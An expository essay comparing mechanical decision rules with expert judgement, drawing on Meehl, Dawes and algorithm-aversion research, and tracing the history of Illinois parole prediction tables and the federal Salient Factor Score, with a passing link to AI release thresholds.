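# Why institutions adopt or resist mechanical decision rules for high-stakes risk

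## What a mechanical decision rule is and how it compares with expert judgement

A mechanical decision rule is a fixed procedure that turns recorded facts into a prediction or a decision in the same way, no matter who applies it. A parole board that adds up points for age and past convictions uses one, and so does a bank that lends to everyone above a certain credit score. The alternative is expert judgement, in which a trained person weighs the facts in their head. Researchers have compared the two since 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a points table for Illinois parolees, and the rules have usually predicted at least as well as the experts. Despite this evidence, only some institutions have bound themselves to a rule. Others consult one and ignore it, and a few have adopted a rule and later dropped it. AI companies and their regulators now face a similar choice about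 whether to rely on a measured number alone to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or release.

Most rules produce a score, and someone has to choose a cut-off, the score at which the decision changes. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases another. If a hospital lowers the score at which it scans patients for a blood clot, it will miss fewer clots but scan more healthy people.

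An override is a person's decision to depart from the rule's result. Rules differ in how freely they allow overrides. Staff may ignore an advisory rule, may depart from a presumptive rule if they record their reasons, and must follow a binding rule. Real arrangements often mix these types. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes wrote that he knew of four American universities that scored applicants with a formula. All four used it only to screen out low scorers, so it was binding below the cut-off, and people chose among the remaining applicants.

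### The comparison since 1954

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, set the terms of the debate in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). The dispute concerns only how to combine data that somebody already has, which may include an interviewer's ratings, as Grove and Meehl later explained in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. A rule can therefore depend on human observation and still be mechanical. The 1954 book reviewed 20 studies, on matters as different as college grades and parole violations, and the formulas did better overall. About ten years later Meehl could find only one example of experts doing better, and Dawes reports that another psychologist, Lewis Goldberg, promptly disputed it.

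*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, is now the standard reference. It pooled the results of 136 earlier comparisons of mechanical prediction with expert judgement in human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and expert judgement did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Meehl gave a lower figure for experts in a 1996 preface, excerpted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, where he wrote that no more than 5% of the 136 studies favoured the clinician.

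In a large share of those studies, rules and experts were about equally accurate, so the figures are stronger evidence that experts rarely beat rules than that rules usually beat experts. A hospital or court that would gain 10% in accuracy has a reason to switch to a rule, but one that would only match its current accuracy needs some other reason.

Critics also object that many of the older studies gave the expert and the formula the same coded facts, so the expert couldn't use anything else they might have noticed. Defenders reply that formulas also tended to do better when clinicians could collect the information they preferred. Critics also complain that the reviews lump together fields with little in common and report overall accuracy without separating missed cases from false alarms. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou,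 2015) makes the complaint about overall accuracy in medicine, where the two errors have very different consequences.

The evidence on criminal risk had its own weaknesses. Existing systematic reviews of tools for predicting violence and offending all concluded that structured methods beat unstructured judgement, but Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found that none had compared the two directly. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, 89% had serious flaws, and many used legal or administrative decisions as a stand-in for somebody's judgement of risk. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* addressed these weaknesses with a pre-registered meta-analysis, meaning that the researchers fixed their methods before they saw the results. It covers 31 studies that compared the two directly, with 45,673 individual judgements of risk, and found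 that the tools still predicted offending significantly better.

The advantage of mechanical rules over experts has not held up as well in medical diagnosis. Sanders and colleagues found 31 studies, containing 46 comparisons between a diagnostic rule and doctors' judgement of the same patients. In 36 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed a similar proportion of cases, though in 9 of those the rule also cleared more patients, sparing them further tests. In 8 the rule missed more cases. In the other 2 it missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

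Two examples from the review show how much the comparison depends on the cut-off. Among 7,940 emergency patients who might have had a clot in the lung, doctors' own estimates picked up 69% of the clots and a points system called the Wells score picked up 68%. In another group of 8,138, a stricter rule that clears a patient only if no warning sign is present picked up 96%, against 71% for the doctors. But the rule cleared 24% of the patients, while the doctors cleared 67%. It is hard to call either more accurate in the second example because they used different cut-offs, and Sanders and colleagues suspect that this explains most of the differences they found.

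The doctors in this review may also have had more help than the experts in the older studies. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, they had used a structured method of data collection, which could include the rule's own variables, before giving their opinion. Most of the studies had weaknesses, some of which would have made the rules look better than they were.

Remus and Jenicke raised an early form of the cut-off objection against Dawes in 1978, arguing that correlations don't account for how much harm different mistakes do. Dawes answered that they hadn't specified any such harms, and that most social choices involve ranking candidates anyway. His answer works well for a university filling a fixed number of places, but poorly for a doctor, who has to decide whether to scan a particular patient rather than rank several.

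### Why simple sums do well

The rules that beat experts are often crude. Dawes called a model "proper" if its weights are those that best fit past cases, as in ordinary regression. An improper model takes its weights from intuition or random numbers, or weights every factor equally. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings of psychology students had a correlation of .19 with the ratings that faculty gave later (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A regression on test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached .38 on new cases. An equally weighted sum of the three reached .48. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, so it is uncertain, but the pattern recurs in four other comparisons that Dawes tabulated.

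| What the judges had to predict | Judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
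| Value of shapes in a laboratory task | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given |

Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, randomized only the size of the weights. They made sure that each factor counted in the right direction, which turned out to matter more for accuracy than the exact weights did.

There is a mathematical reason. Take *M* factors in standard units, where *r*₁ to *r*ₘ are their correlations with the outcome and *r̄* is their average correlation with one another. The correlation of their plain sum with the outcome is

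(*r*₁ + … + *r*ₘ) / √(*M* + *M*(*M* − 1)*r̄*)

The denominator can never exceed *M*, so when every factor correlates positively with the outcome, the sum predicts at least as well as the average factor, and usually better. Three factors that each correlate .3 with the outcome and .2 with each other give .9/√4.2, or about .44. Fine-tuning the weights adds little, because sums with different weights tend to agree. Even if *X* and *Y* are unrelated, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* correlate at .80. With few past cases, tuning can do harm because the "best" weights partly fit noise. According to Dawes, regression weights need 15 or 20 cases per factor to beat equal weights on new data.

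Mechanical rules still need experts to identify which facts matter and in which direction. Dawes cites a study in which expert doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the features they had coded did predict survival.

Experts are also inconsistent, which is why a formula that merely imitates a judge tends to outperform the judge. It applies the person's own policy without being influenced by mood or the previous file. Dawes knew of only one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt slightly better than formulas built to imitate them. Goldberg reanalysed the data and reversed the result. The simplest rule, the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, classified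 48 of the 60 firms correctly, while the officers averaged 44.4.

### The broken leg

Meehl's 1954 book also gave the classic example of when to override a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then the professor's doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Broken legs are too rare to be included in the formula, so a person who knows about this one should depart from the result.

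The broken-leg example is persuasive because the fact is easy to verify and its effect is nearly certain. Most grounds for an override, such as an applicant seeming unusually driven or a prisoner seeming sincere, have neither property. If a rule gets 70% of yes-or-no cases right, reversing its decisions at random would be right only 30% of the time. When both kinds of error are equally harmful, overriding the rule helps only if a person can pick out cases in which it is wrong more often than not. A broken leg meets that standard, but a good impression at an interview probably doesn't.

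Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in *Science* in 1989 that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. One reason is that people more easily remember striking cases that contradicted the statistical prediction. Another is that judgements can be self-fulfilling. In an example Dawes borrows, a waiter decides that a table will tip badly, gives it poor service and receives a small tip, which appears to confirm the judgement. Exceptions also harm people who go unnoticed. A university that admits a low scorer for a special talent turns away a higher scorer, who might have shown equal talent if anyone had looked.

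### What people do after a rule errs

Goldberg had built a formula for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis, and no clinician on record had beaten it. Dawes saw one hospital use it, a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor. The hospital dropped the formula because it made obvious errors, even though the clinicians made more of them.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested that reaction in the laboratory. In the first study, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students would do, using eight facts about each. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw the true results, some made 15 predictions of their own, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay in the next ten rounds. Four further studies varied the task, the pay and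 the person whose predictions were the alternative to the model's.

The model predicted more accurately than people in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task, and 90% to 97% larger when the task was to rank American states by airline traffic. Yet people who had watched the model work were less likely to choose it. This was true even of participants who had seen it outperform them. That narrower result was not statistically significant in one of the smaller studies, but it was in a repeat with 1,036 people. In the first study, trust in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had watched the model. Trust in one's own predictions fell only from 2.70 to 2.47 after people saw their own record, a drop that could have been chance.

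People who had no experience of the model trusted it more than they trusted themselves. This finding largely reconciles the paper with the best-known study that seems to contradict it. In that study, published in 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people preferred advice from an algorithm to the same advice from other people, and called this "algorithm appreciation". They also objected that readers had cited the earlier paper as a measure of how often people use algorithms at all, when it concerns what happens after people see an algorithm err.

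Later research has mostly examined when each reaction occurs, and a universal dislike of algorithms now looks unlikely. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies built around the idea that people welcome AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise resist it. In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) drew on 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments. They argue that resistance depends heavily on context, is changing fast, and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

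But high stakes seem to strengthen the dislike of algorithms. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) gave 143 German students a choice between an algorithm that would succeed 70% of the time and a human expert who would succeed 60% of the time, with the same odds and a €4 payment for success in every scenario. The human was chosen by 49% of students when the task was driving passengers, reading medical scans or assessing criminal files, compared with 29% when it was matchmaking, recipes or weather forecasts. The size of the gap deserves some caution because each scenario had only 22 to 25 students and nobody's health was really at risk.

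Training may make less difference than people hope. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared United States Military Academy cadets with the general public on a task with machine advice. The cadets rejected correct advice 44.4% of the time and the public 45.1%.

Attempts to reduce algorithm aversion have had modest success. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 32 experiments and found an overall effect of 0.23, which is small by the usual conventions. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its results, even slightly. A presumptive rule should therefore be easier to introduce than a binding one, but it also allows the overrides that make rules less accurate.

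### Why an institution might bind itself

An institution that uses a rule for years will certainly see it make mistakes, so the 2015 experiments are closer to its situation than the experiments on first impressions. But individual psychology cannot explain why one institution binds itself to a rule while another, staffed by similar people, refuses. Four explanations are worth testing against the historical cases.

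Professional status is the standing and independence that an occupation gains from other people's trust in its judgement. A rule that any clerk can apply threatens that status, so we would expect strong professions to resist rules and weak ones to give in. The experiments offer some support for this. Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's judgement than over their own. Their paper also cites earlier research in which people thought less of professionals who consulted an algorithm than of those who consulted a colleague.

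Liability, meaning exposure to legal blame for a decision that turns out badly, can encourage or discourage the use of a mechanical rule. A doctor who followed an accepted rule has a defence, while departing from it gives the other side evidence. But a hospital that adopts a rule known to miss one case in fifty has accepted those misses in advance and in writing.

Legibility is how easily outsiders can see and check the way an institution reached a decision. A points table is more legible than a committee's impression. That helps an institution that needs to prove its fairness, but gives critics something definite to attack.

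A scandal is a public failure that discredits the existing way of making decisions, whether by people or by a rule. If scandals drive change, reforms should soon follow them and move away from whatever method was in place, even when the replacement is no more accurate.

The historian Theodore Porter combined several of these ideas in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He argued that institutions adopt numerical rules when outsiders distrust them. In his view, a secure elite can rely on discretion, but officials who face suspicious legislators, rivals or courts turn to explicit calculation because a number seems to take the decision out of their hands. Porter's main American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, whose methods for weighing the costs and benefits of dams and waterways became fixed rules as powerful opponents contested its projects. Accuracy plays little part in this account, which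 would explain why seventy years of accuracy studies have had so little effect on institutions.

Two episodes in Dawes fit the thesis well, although Dawes told them for other reasons. In 1970 Dawes proposed that a University of Oregon committee use a points system to divide cuts in fellowships among departments, and was told "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system, after realising that it could not defend cuts based on intuition. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups opposed it. Two researchers asked policymakers what they cared about, had ballistics experts rate each bullet on those criteria, and weighted the criteria equally because nobody could agree on any other weighting. The city council and the other parties accepted the bullet that scored highest. Only eight bullets were serious candidates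 under any weighting, so the formula's precision may have mattered less than its giving both sides a procedure they could accept.

A rival explanation is that institutions adopt rules where they are cheap. A formula costs something to build and almost nothing to apply to each new case, while an expert costs the same every time. If the two are often about equally accurate, as the 136 studies suggest, cost alone could explain the choice, without any appeal to distrust. Rules should then spread where institutions make many decisions and have good records of how earlier cases turned out. Porter's thesis predicts rules even where they are slow and expensive, provided that the people in charge have powerful critics. Decisions that are rare, expensive to model and fiercely contested are therefore the best cases for testing the two explanations against each other.

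## Parole prediction in Illinois and the federal parole guidelines, 1928 to 1984

Parole boards met both conditions that might lead an institution to adopt a rule. They made thousands of similar decisions and had records of how earlier ones had turned out, and they had powerful critics. Two American boards adopted scores that worked in almost the same way, but the Illinois score, in use from 1933, was advisory, while the federal score, introduced in 1972, was presumptive.

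Parole is supervised, conditional release before the end of a sentence. Parole mattered so much because of the indeterminate sentence, in which a judge set a wide range of years and a board chose the release date within it. Reformers in the early twentieth century wanted the length of imprisonment to depend on the individual and on signs of reform. According to Harcourt's *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (2003), every American state and the federal government had indeterminate sentencing by 1970.

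### How the Illinois board decided

Until 1927 a supervisor and three assistants handled parole for an Illinois prison population of more than 7,000. They spent two or three minutes with a prisoner and relied mainly on the prosecution's statement and a synopsis of the case. The files were so disorganized that researchers sometimes needed two or three days to sort and read one.

The system was also corrupt. In 1926 prisoners killed a deputy warden during an escape, and police who searched the office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole for money and political favours. In response, the governor appointed a commission of outside experts that included Burgess, as Stevenson and Cox recount in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2026).

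In 1927 the legislature enlarged the board to a supervisor and nine members and gave it money for investigators. Panels of three now sat at the main prisons (Joliet, Menard and Pontiac), and the full board reviewed their recommendations. When the researchers asked how the board decided, its chair listed the prisoner's history, education, apparent mentality, former associates, conduct in prison and trade. The members then added their own conclusions from several interviews.

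The parole board had aims besides predicting behaviour. In a report that the researchers considered typical, one panel explained that it had paroled a burglar with no previous record but would keep his associate in prison to teach him "a substantial lesson". Harcourt notes that statements from judges and prosecutors influenced the board more than any other material, and that many files contained evidence that hired lawyers or a politician had been involved.

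### Burgess's points table

Burgess wanted to know which facts in the files were associated with success on parole. He took 1,000 consecutive parolees from each of the three prisons, counting back from the end of 1924, so that every man had been out for at least two and a half years. Burgess counted as failures the men who committed a new crime (a major violation) or broke a parole rule (a minor one). Hakeem (1945), in *Glueck Method of Parole Prediction Applied to 1,861 Cases of Burglars*, used the same definition and gave examples of minor violations, such as leaving the state or riding in a car without permission.

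The final score used 21 factors. They included the crime, the sentence, and the man's criminal record, work, marriage, age, neighbourhood and punishments in prison. Psychiatrists supplied his mental age, personality type and prognosis. Two other factors were his father's nationality and his "social type", with categories such as hobo, gangster, farm boy and ne'er-do-well. For each factor, a man received one point if people in his category had violated parole less often than average. Burgess added up the points and calculated a violation rate for each band of scores.

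Schuessler's *Parole Prediction* (1955) reprints the result. The table covers 1,000 of the 3,000 men, and its overall violation rate of 28.5% is almost exactly Joliet's.

| Favourable factors | Men | Minor violations | Major violations | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% | none | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 5.5% | 3.3% | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 7.0% | 8.1% | 15.1% |
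| 11 | 110 | 13.6% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 19.3% | 14.8% | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 15.0% | 28.9% | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 23.4% | 43.7% | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 12.0% | 64.0% | 76.0% |

A hypothetical burglar at Joliet is married, has worked steadily, has no earlier convictions and has kept the prison rules. *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (Burgess, 1936) lists all four as signs of a good risk, so he starts with four points. He gets a fifth because his father came from Italy, and Italians were among the groups with the lowest violation rates. He gets a sixth because the staff class him as a farm boy, a type with a violation rate of 16.7% at Joliet, well below the prison's average. If six of the other 15 factors also favour him, his total is 12, and 15.1% of the men in that band violated parole.

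The same man would have scored two points lower if the staff had classed him as a ne'er-do-well and his father had come from Germany. Men with German fathers were among the groups with the highest violation rates, and ne'er-do-wells at Joliet had a rate of 63%. The lower score would put him in a band where 34.1% violated parole. His estimated risk would more than double, although his crime, criminal record and conduct in prison were unchanged.

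Although violation rates in Burgess's table ranged from 1.5% to 76%, few men were at either end. A board that expected all 1,000 men to keep parole would have been wrong about the 285 who violated it. A board that expected failure only in the two lowest bands would have identified 76 violators, misjudged 34 men who kept parole and missed 209 violators. That makes 243 mistakes, only 15% fewer. This reduction was fairly typical. Schuessler reports that the sociologists Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan later applied a similar test to 22 published tables and found an average reduction in errors of 16%.

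The table was more useful to a board willing to keep many people in prison. With a cut-off of ten points, such a board would have released 603 of the men, about 14% of whom would have violated parole. It would have kept in prison 202 men who would have violated parole and 195 who would not. These figures are probably too favourable, because Burgess tested the score on the same men he had used to decide which categories earned points.

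### The actuaries and their reports

Illinois began using the method within five years. John Landesco, who had worked on the 1928 study, now sat on the parole board. He urged the legislature to act, and in 1933 it passed a law to hire sociologists and actuaries who would make predictions about every man considered for parole. Ferris Laune became "Sociologist and Actuary" at Joliet, and by 1939 the board had three such officials.

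By 1936 each of the three prisons had its own table, with nine bands at Joliet, twelve at Pontiac and eighteen at Menard. The actuary told the board what share of the men in a prisoner's group were likely to violate parole, for example 30%. Board members also had a psychiatrist's report, a criminal history for Chicago cases, a parole officer's report on the man's job and home, and their own interview with him. Burgess told a meeting of prison officials that board members had to use their own judgement, because a prediction used "too mechanically" did not serve its purpose. Parole officers also received the predictions, so that they could concentrate on the men most likely to fail.

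Board members did not have to record when they disagreed with a report, so it is hard to tell how much the reports changed their decisions. Burgess offered some indirect evidence from one prison, where 40% fewer parolees failed than the table predicted. After he adjusted for the board's choice of lower-risk men, failures were still 18.8% below the prediction. Those figures imply that choosing lower-risk men accounted for roughly two thirds of the improvement. But the board might have chosen many of the same men without a score, since its members would have favored men with a steady job and a clean record anyway.

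Ohlin, who worked as a sociologist-actuary in the Illinois prisons, published a revised method in 1951. He found that a table with 12 factors predicted as well as one with Burgess's 21. He also began counting a category only if its violation rate was reliably different from the average and had stayed that way over time. A prisoner's score was the number of favourable categories minus the number of unfavourable ones. Among 4,941 men paroled between 1940 and 1945, violation rates ran from 3% for scores of 5 or more to 75% for scores of −5 and −6.

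Many of the "facts" used to calculate the score were still opinions. When staff reclassified a sample of prisoners by social type a year later, they agreed with the first classification in 83% of cases.

### What the critics objected to

The criminologists Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, who were building their own tables at Harvard, objected almost at once that Burgess gave every factor the same weight. George Vold tested this objection on 1,192 Minnesota cases and found that weighted and unweighted scores ranked prisoners in nearly the same order, with a correlation of .92. In 1954 Bernard Kirby found that the best-fitting weights for 455 federal parolees did only slightly better than arbitrary ones. These results agree with Dawes's later findings on simple sums.

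Equal weights can be unfair even if they reduce accuracy only slightly. Hakeem measured how closely 23 factors were related to the outcome of parole among 1,861 burglars, using a coefficient in which 0 means no relation. The coefficient was .27 for previous criminal record and only .08 for the birthplace of the prisoner's parents. Yet in Burgess's score, a prisoner could gain as many points for his father's nationality as for a clean record. These errors may largely cancel out across 1,000 prisoners, but a prisoner who loses a point this way is still left with a worse score.

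The strongest factor in Hakeem's study, at .31, was the prognosis psychiatrists and sociologists made after studying the whole case. Among men with a favourable prognosis, 73% kept parole, compared with 27% of those with an unfavourable one. Expert opinion was therefore useful as one factor in a prediction, but the study didn't test whether it predicted better than a complete score.

Laune thought that the prison files left out what mattered most, and that other prisoners might know it. In 1934 he asked several inmates for their hunches about how 150 men they knew would do on parole. Nathan Leopold, who was serving a life sentence for a notorious murder, helped to develop the idea. By 1950 researchers could check the hunches about 110 of the men, and found them slightly less accurate than Burgess's method. Neither was much better than assuming the average risk for everyone.

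A more damaging problem was that the tables went out of date. Barkev Sanders built a table from 5,683 federal prisoners released in the year to June 1934 and tested it on 2,838 released in the next six months. In the second group, violation rates no longer rose steadily from the low-risk to the high-risk categories. Schuessler writes that violation rates among men paroled in Illinois in 1939 and 1940 averaged about 13 percentage points below what a 1938 table had predicted. Ohlin confirmed the drop among 8,013 parolees and found that the number of violations in the first year of parole bore a steady relation to the five-year total, so the actuaries could correct the table every year without waiting for each parole to end.

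The Illinois table overstated everyone's risk but still ranked the risk bands in the right order, so the board could use it to compare prisoners. A fixed cut-off, such as refusing parole to anyone with a risk above 40%, would have kept men in prison because of an outdated average. In Sanders's follow-up, the order itself was unreliable, and adjusting the percentages could not have fixed that.

Part of the instability probably arose because the tables predicted parole violations, a proxy for the crime that the board cared about. The actuaries could count only the warrants that parole officials issued, so stricter supervision could raise the number of violations even if parolees behaved no worse.

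Other critics believed that human nature was too variable for such predictions, or that a table couldn't do justice to an individual. Burgess replied that the rates applied to groups, and agreed that nobody could tell whether a particular man would be among the 15% who succeeded or the 85% who failed. A board that relies on interviews faces the same uncertainty, but has no error rate to report.

The board also had a practical reason for caution. Chicago newspapers ran editorials with titles such as "Sloppy Parole", and one listed five crimes by parolees in three days. If the board had released 200 men from the best band, it could have expected about three to violate parole, and any of them might have appeared on the front page. The newspapers would not have written about men kept in prison who would have done no harm. Burgess accepted that the board had to consider the public, particularly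 when feeling against a prisoner was strong.

Low risk was therefore not enough to secure release. One man at Joliet had pleaded guilty to a murder committed during an attempted robbery and had been in prison since 1922. By 1942 he had a long record of good work and a family that still wrote and visited. Ohlin's table put him in the lowest-risk band, where only 3% violated parole, but the score did not measure how long he should be punished for the murder. He left prison in 1943, after 21 years, and completed his parole.

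### Parentage, race and eugenics

Burgess found the lowest violation rates among recent immigrant groups such as Italians, Poles and Lithuanians, and the highest among the Irish, British and Germans. He counted the Black men in his sample as a group but, as Harcourt notes, did not report how often they violated parole. Hakeem left Black parolees out of his study. Ohlin's 12 factors included neither race nor parents' nationality, but an early California score included race as one of only four factors.

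Stevenson and Cox argue that the early scores grew out of eugenic criminology, whose proponents blamed crime mainly on inborn defects and wanted to separate "born criminals" from people who could reform. Their case is clearest for the Gluecks, who believed that some people were born with criminal tendencies and wanted tribunals that could lock them up for life. The evidence is less direct for Burgess. He was a member of the American Eugenics Society, and he and Robert Park praised the eugenicist Charles Davenport in a textbook they wrote together. He also used separate categories for Black areas in his private notes on neighbourhoods.

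Parole was supposed to reward reform, but only one of the factors in Burgess's score, the record of punishments, clearly measured how a man had behaved in prison. Almost all the others were fixed by the time he arrived. Stevenson and Cox conclude from this that the score sorted men by how criminal they were thought to be by nature, or at least by the time they were sentenced.

Some of this has a simpler explanation. Burgess worked from the files he had, which contained a lot about a man's past and little about any change in him. He belonged to a school of sociology known for tracing crime to poverty and unstable neighbourhoods, and many of his factors describe a man's circumstances. Stevenson and Cox acknowledge much of this. They write that membership of the society made him a man of his time, and that these origins don't automatically condemn later tools. The history is convincing evidence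 that eugenic ideas shaped the categories that seemed natural to Burgess, but weaker evidence that he designed the score for a eugenic purpose.

### The Salient Factor Score

As late as 1961, only one state besides Illinois used statistical predictions in parole decisions. The important change came in the federal system, where the United States Board of Parole decided when to release federal prisoners. In the early 1970s, a research team led by Don Gottfredson and Leslie Wilkins studied how the board made its decisions. The team found that the seriousness of the crime and the prisoner's apparent risk of reoffending explained much of the variation in time served.

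The team turned that finding into a grid. The rows ranked offences by severity, and the columns grouped prisoners by a new Salient Factor Score, in which a higher number meant a lower risk. Each cell gave the range of months that a prisoner with a good record in custody would normally serve. The researchers based these ranges largely on the board's own past decisions, much like the formulas in Dawes's table that imitated a judge, but they tested the risk score against what released prisoners had actually done. They calculated the score by Burgess's method of adding up points, chosen for its "simplicity and ease of calculation", in the words of the score's designers, quoted by Harcourt.

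The score originally had nine items. A 1977 version dropped two of them, education and plans to live with a spouse or children, leaving seven items worth up to 11 points:

| Item | Most points |
|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 3 |
| Prior incarcerations | 2 |
| Age at first commitment | 2 |
| Offence did not involve car theft or cheques | 1 |
| No earlier parole revocation | 1 |
| No history of opiate dependence | 1 |
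| Recent employment | 1 |

A hypothetical prisoner gets 2 points for having only one prior conviction, 2 for no prior incarceration and 1 for being first committed at the age of 24. He gets another point each for the type of offence, for never having had parole revoked and for having no drug dependence. He gets no point for employment because he had no steady job before his arrest, so his total is 8, which puts him in the second-best group. The grid of the mid-1970s gave that group a range of about 16 to 20 months for an offence of moderate severity. A steady job would have raised his score to 9 and moved him into the best group, with a range of about 12 to 16 months. The range for the worst group was about 24 to 30 months.

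The board piloted the system at prisons in the Northeast starting in October 1972 and extended it nationwide over the next two years. Hearing examiners, who were employees rather than board members, interviewed the prisoner, looked up the applicable range in the guidelines table and recommended a release date. They could recommend a date outside the range if they explained why in writing. Once the system was established, more than 80% of decisions fell within the ranges.

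About four in five decisions agreed with the grid, but many would have done so without it, because its ranges came from the board's earlier practice. Examiners also had discretion within a range and had to judge each crime's severity category. The grid probably had more effect on unusual decisions, which now required an explanation that a prisoner could challenge on appeal.

The Parole Commission and Reorganization Act of 1976 wrote this arrangement into law. It replaced the board with the United States Parole Commission and required the commission to issue guidelines, which it could depart from only for good cause and with specific written reasons.

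### Harcourt's argument against prediction

Most of the points in the federal score came from a prisoner's criminal history. Harcourt sees this as part of a long trend in which rules dropped family and neighbourhood and concentrated on criminal history. The change removed the factors that now look most offensive, but it also made the scores depend more on earlier decisions by police, prosecutors and courts.

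He developed the criticism in *Against Prediction* (2006). The sociologist Peter Moskos, who found the book convincing, summarises its three main points: prediction can undermine crime prevention, it distorts the racial make-up of prisons, and it changes people's idea of just punishment. The racial distortion comes from a feedback loop. If police watch one group more closely, they catch more of its offenders, its members acquire longer records, and a score based on those records then keeps them in prison longer.

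The argument about crime prevention depends on how people respond to the risk of punishment. If police concentrate on a high-crime group whose members are hard to deter, people outside the group who would have responded to the threat of arrest face less of it and may commit more crime, so total crime could rise. Showing that this happens requires evidence about how differently the groups respond, and such evidence is scarce. The argument also applies less well to parole than to policing, because prison keeps a person from committing crimes against the public even if the threat of punishment has little effect on him. The feedback loop is the stronger objection to a parole score because it requires only unequal enforcement.

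### Why the federal board accepted a stronger rule

Neither cost nor professional status explains the difference between the two boards. Illinois already paid actuaries to prepare the predictions, and making them presumptive would have cost little more. Parole was not an established profession with its own training in either system, and political appointees sat on both boards. Harcourt's argument that discretion lasted as long as it did in parole because governments lacked the money for statistics fits Illinois before 1933, but not the four decades when the state had the statistics and kept them advisory.

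Pressure from outsiders is a better explanation, although Illinois does not easily fit a simple version of Porter's thesis, that officials turn to numbers when powerful outsiders distrust them. The Illinois board had been through a bribery scandal and faced a hostile press, yet it did not bind itself to prediction scores. The kind of pressure seems to have mattered. Newspapers attacked the board when a parolee committed a crime, and pointing out that he came from a low-risk group would hardly have calmed them. A board with such critics has good reason to keep the power to refuse a notorious prisoner, whatever his score.

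The federal board's critics wanted explanations and consistency. The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis had attacked it in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) for exercising enormous power without giving reasons. Prisoners' complaints about parole gained attention after the 1971 uprising at Attica, a New York state prison. The following year, a House subcommittee under Robert Kastenmeier held hearings on parole reform. A grid with written reasons answered these complaints because it let the board show that it treated similar prisoners alike.

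Court pressure can help to explain why the federal guidelines spread and lasted, but Congress and academic critics are more likely to have influenced their beginning. In June 1972, in *Morrissey v. Brewer*, the Supreme Court required hearings before officials sent a parolee back to prison, but that case did not cover the original decision to grant parole. The main federal rulings that required reasons for refusing parole came in 1973 and 1974, after the pilot had begun. In *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974), an appeals court also required the board to publish its guidelines and invite public comment before adopting them. The board may have expected these rulings, however.

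Illinois board members travelled to the prisons and saw the candidates themselves, but the federal board was handing hearings over to examiners in several regions. Without a common standard, a prisoner's release date could depend on which examiners he met. A presumptive rule let the members in Washington keep control of policy while giving up individual cases. Because it mostly restricted their employees' discretion, it was easier for them to accept than a rule restricting their own.

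The federal grid also covered more of what parole board members cared about. The Illinois tables predicted only parole violations, so a binding rule based on them would have forced the Illinois board to ignore the seriousness of the crime. The federal grid had a separate axis for severity and took its ranges largely from the federal board's existing practice, so members could accept it without changing their views on punishment very much.

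We can't separate these causes with only two boards, about 40 years apart. The timing supports Congress over the courts as the original source of pressure, but the need to supervise examiners could have produced something similar without either. The comparison does suggest that accuracy was not decisive, because the federal score used a method very like one that Illinois had treated as mere advice for decades.

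### The end of federal parole

The guidelines made the board's decisions easier to defend but weakened the case for having a board. Parole boards existed because officials supposedly needed to watch a prisoner for some time to tell whether he had reformed. All seven items in the 1977 score described the offence or his life before the current sentence, so nothing he did in prison could improve his score. The commission began to give prisoners a presumptive release date early in their sentences. If officials could calculate the date that early, a judge could calculate it at sentencing.

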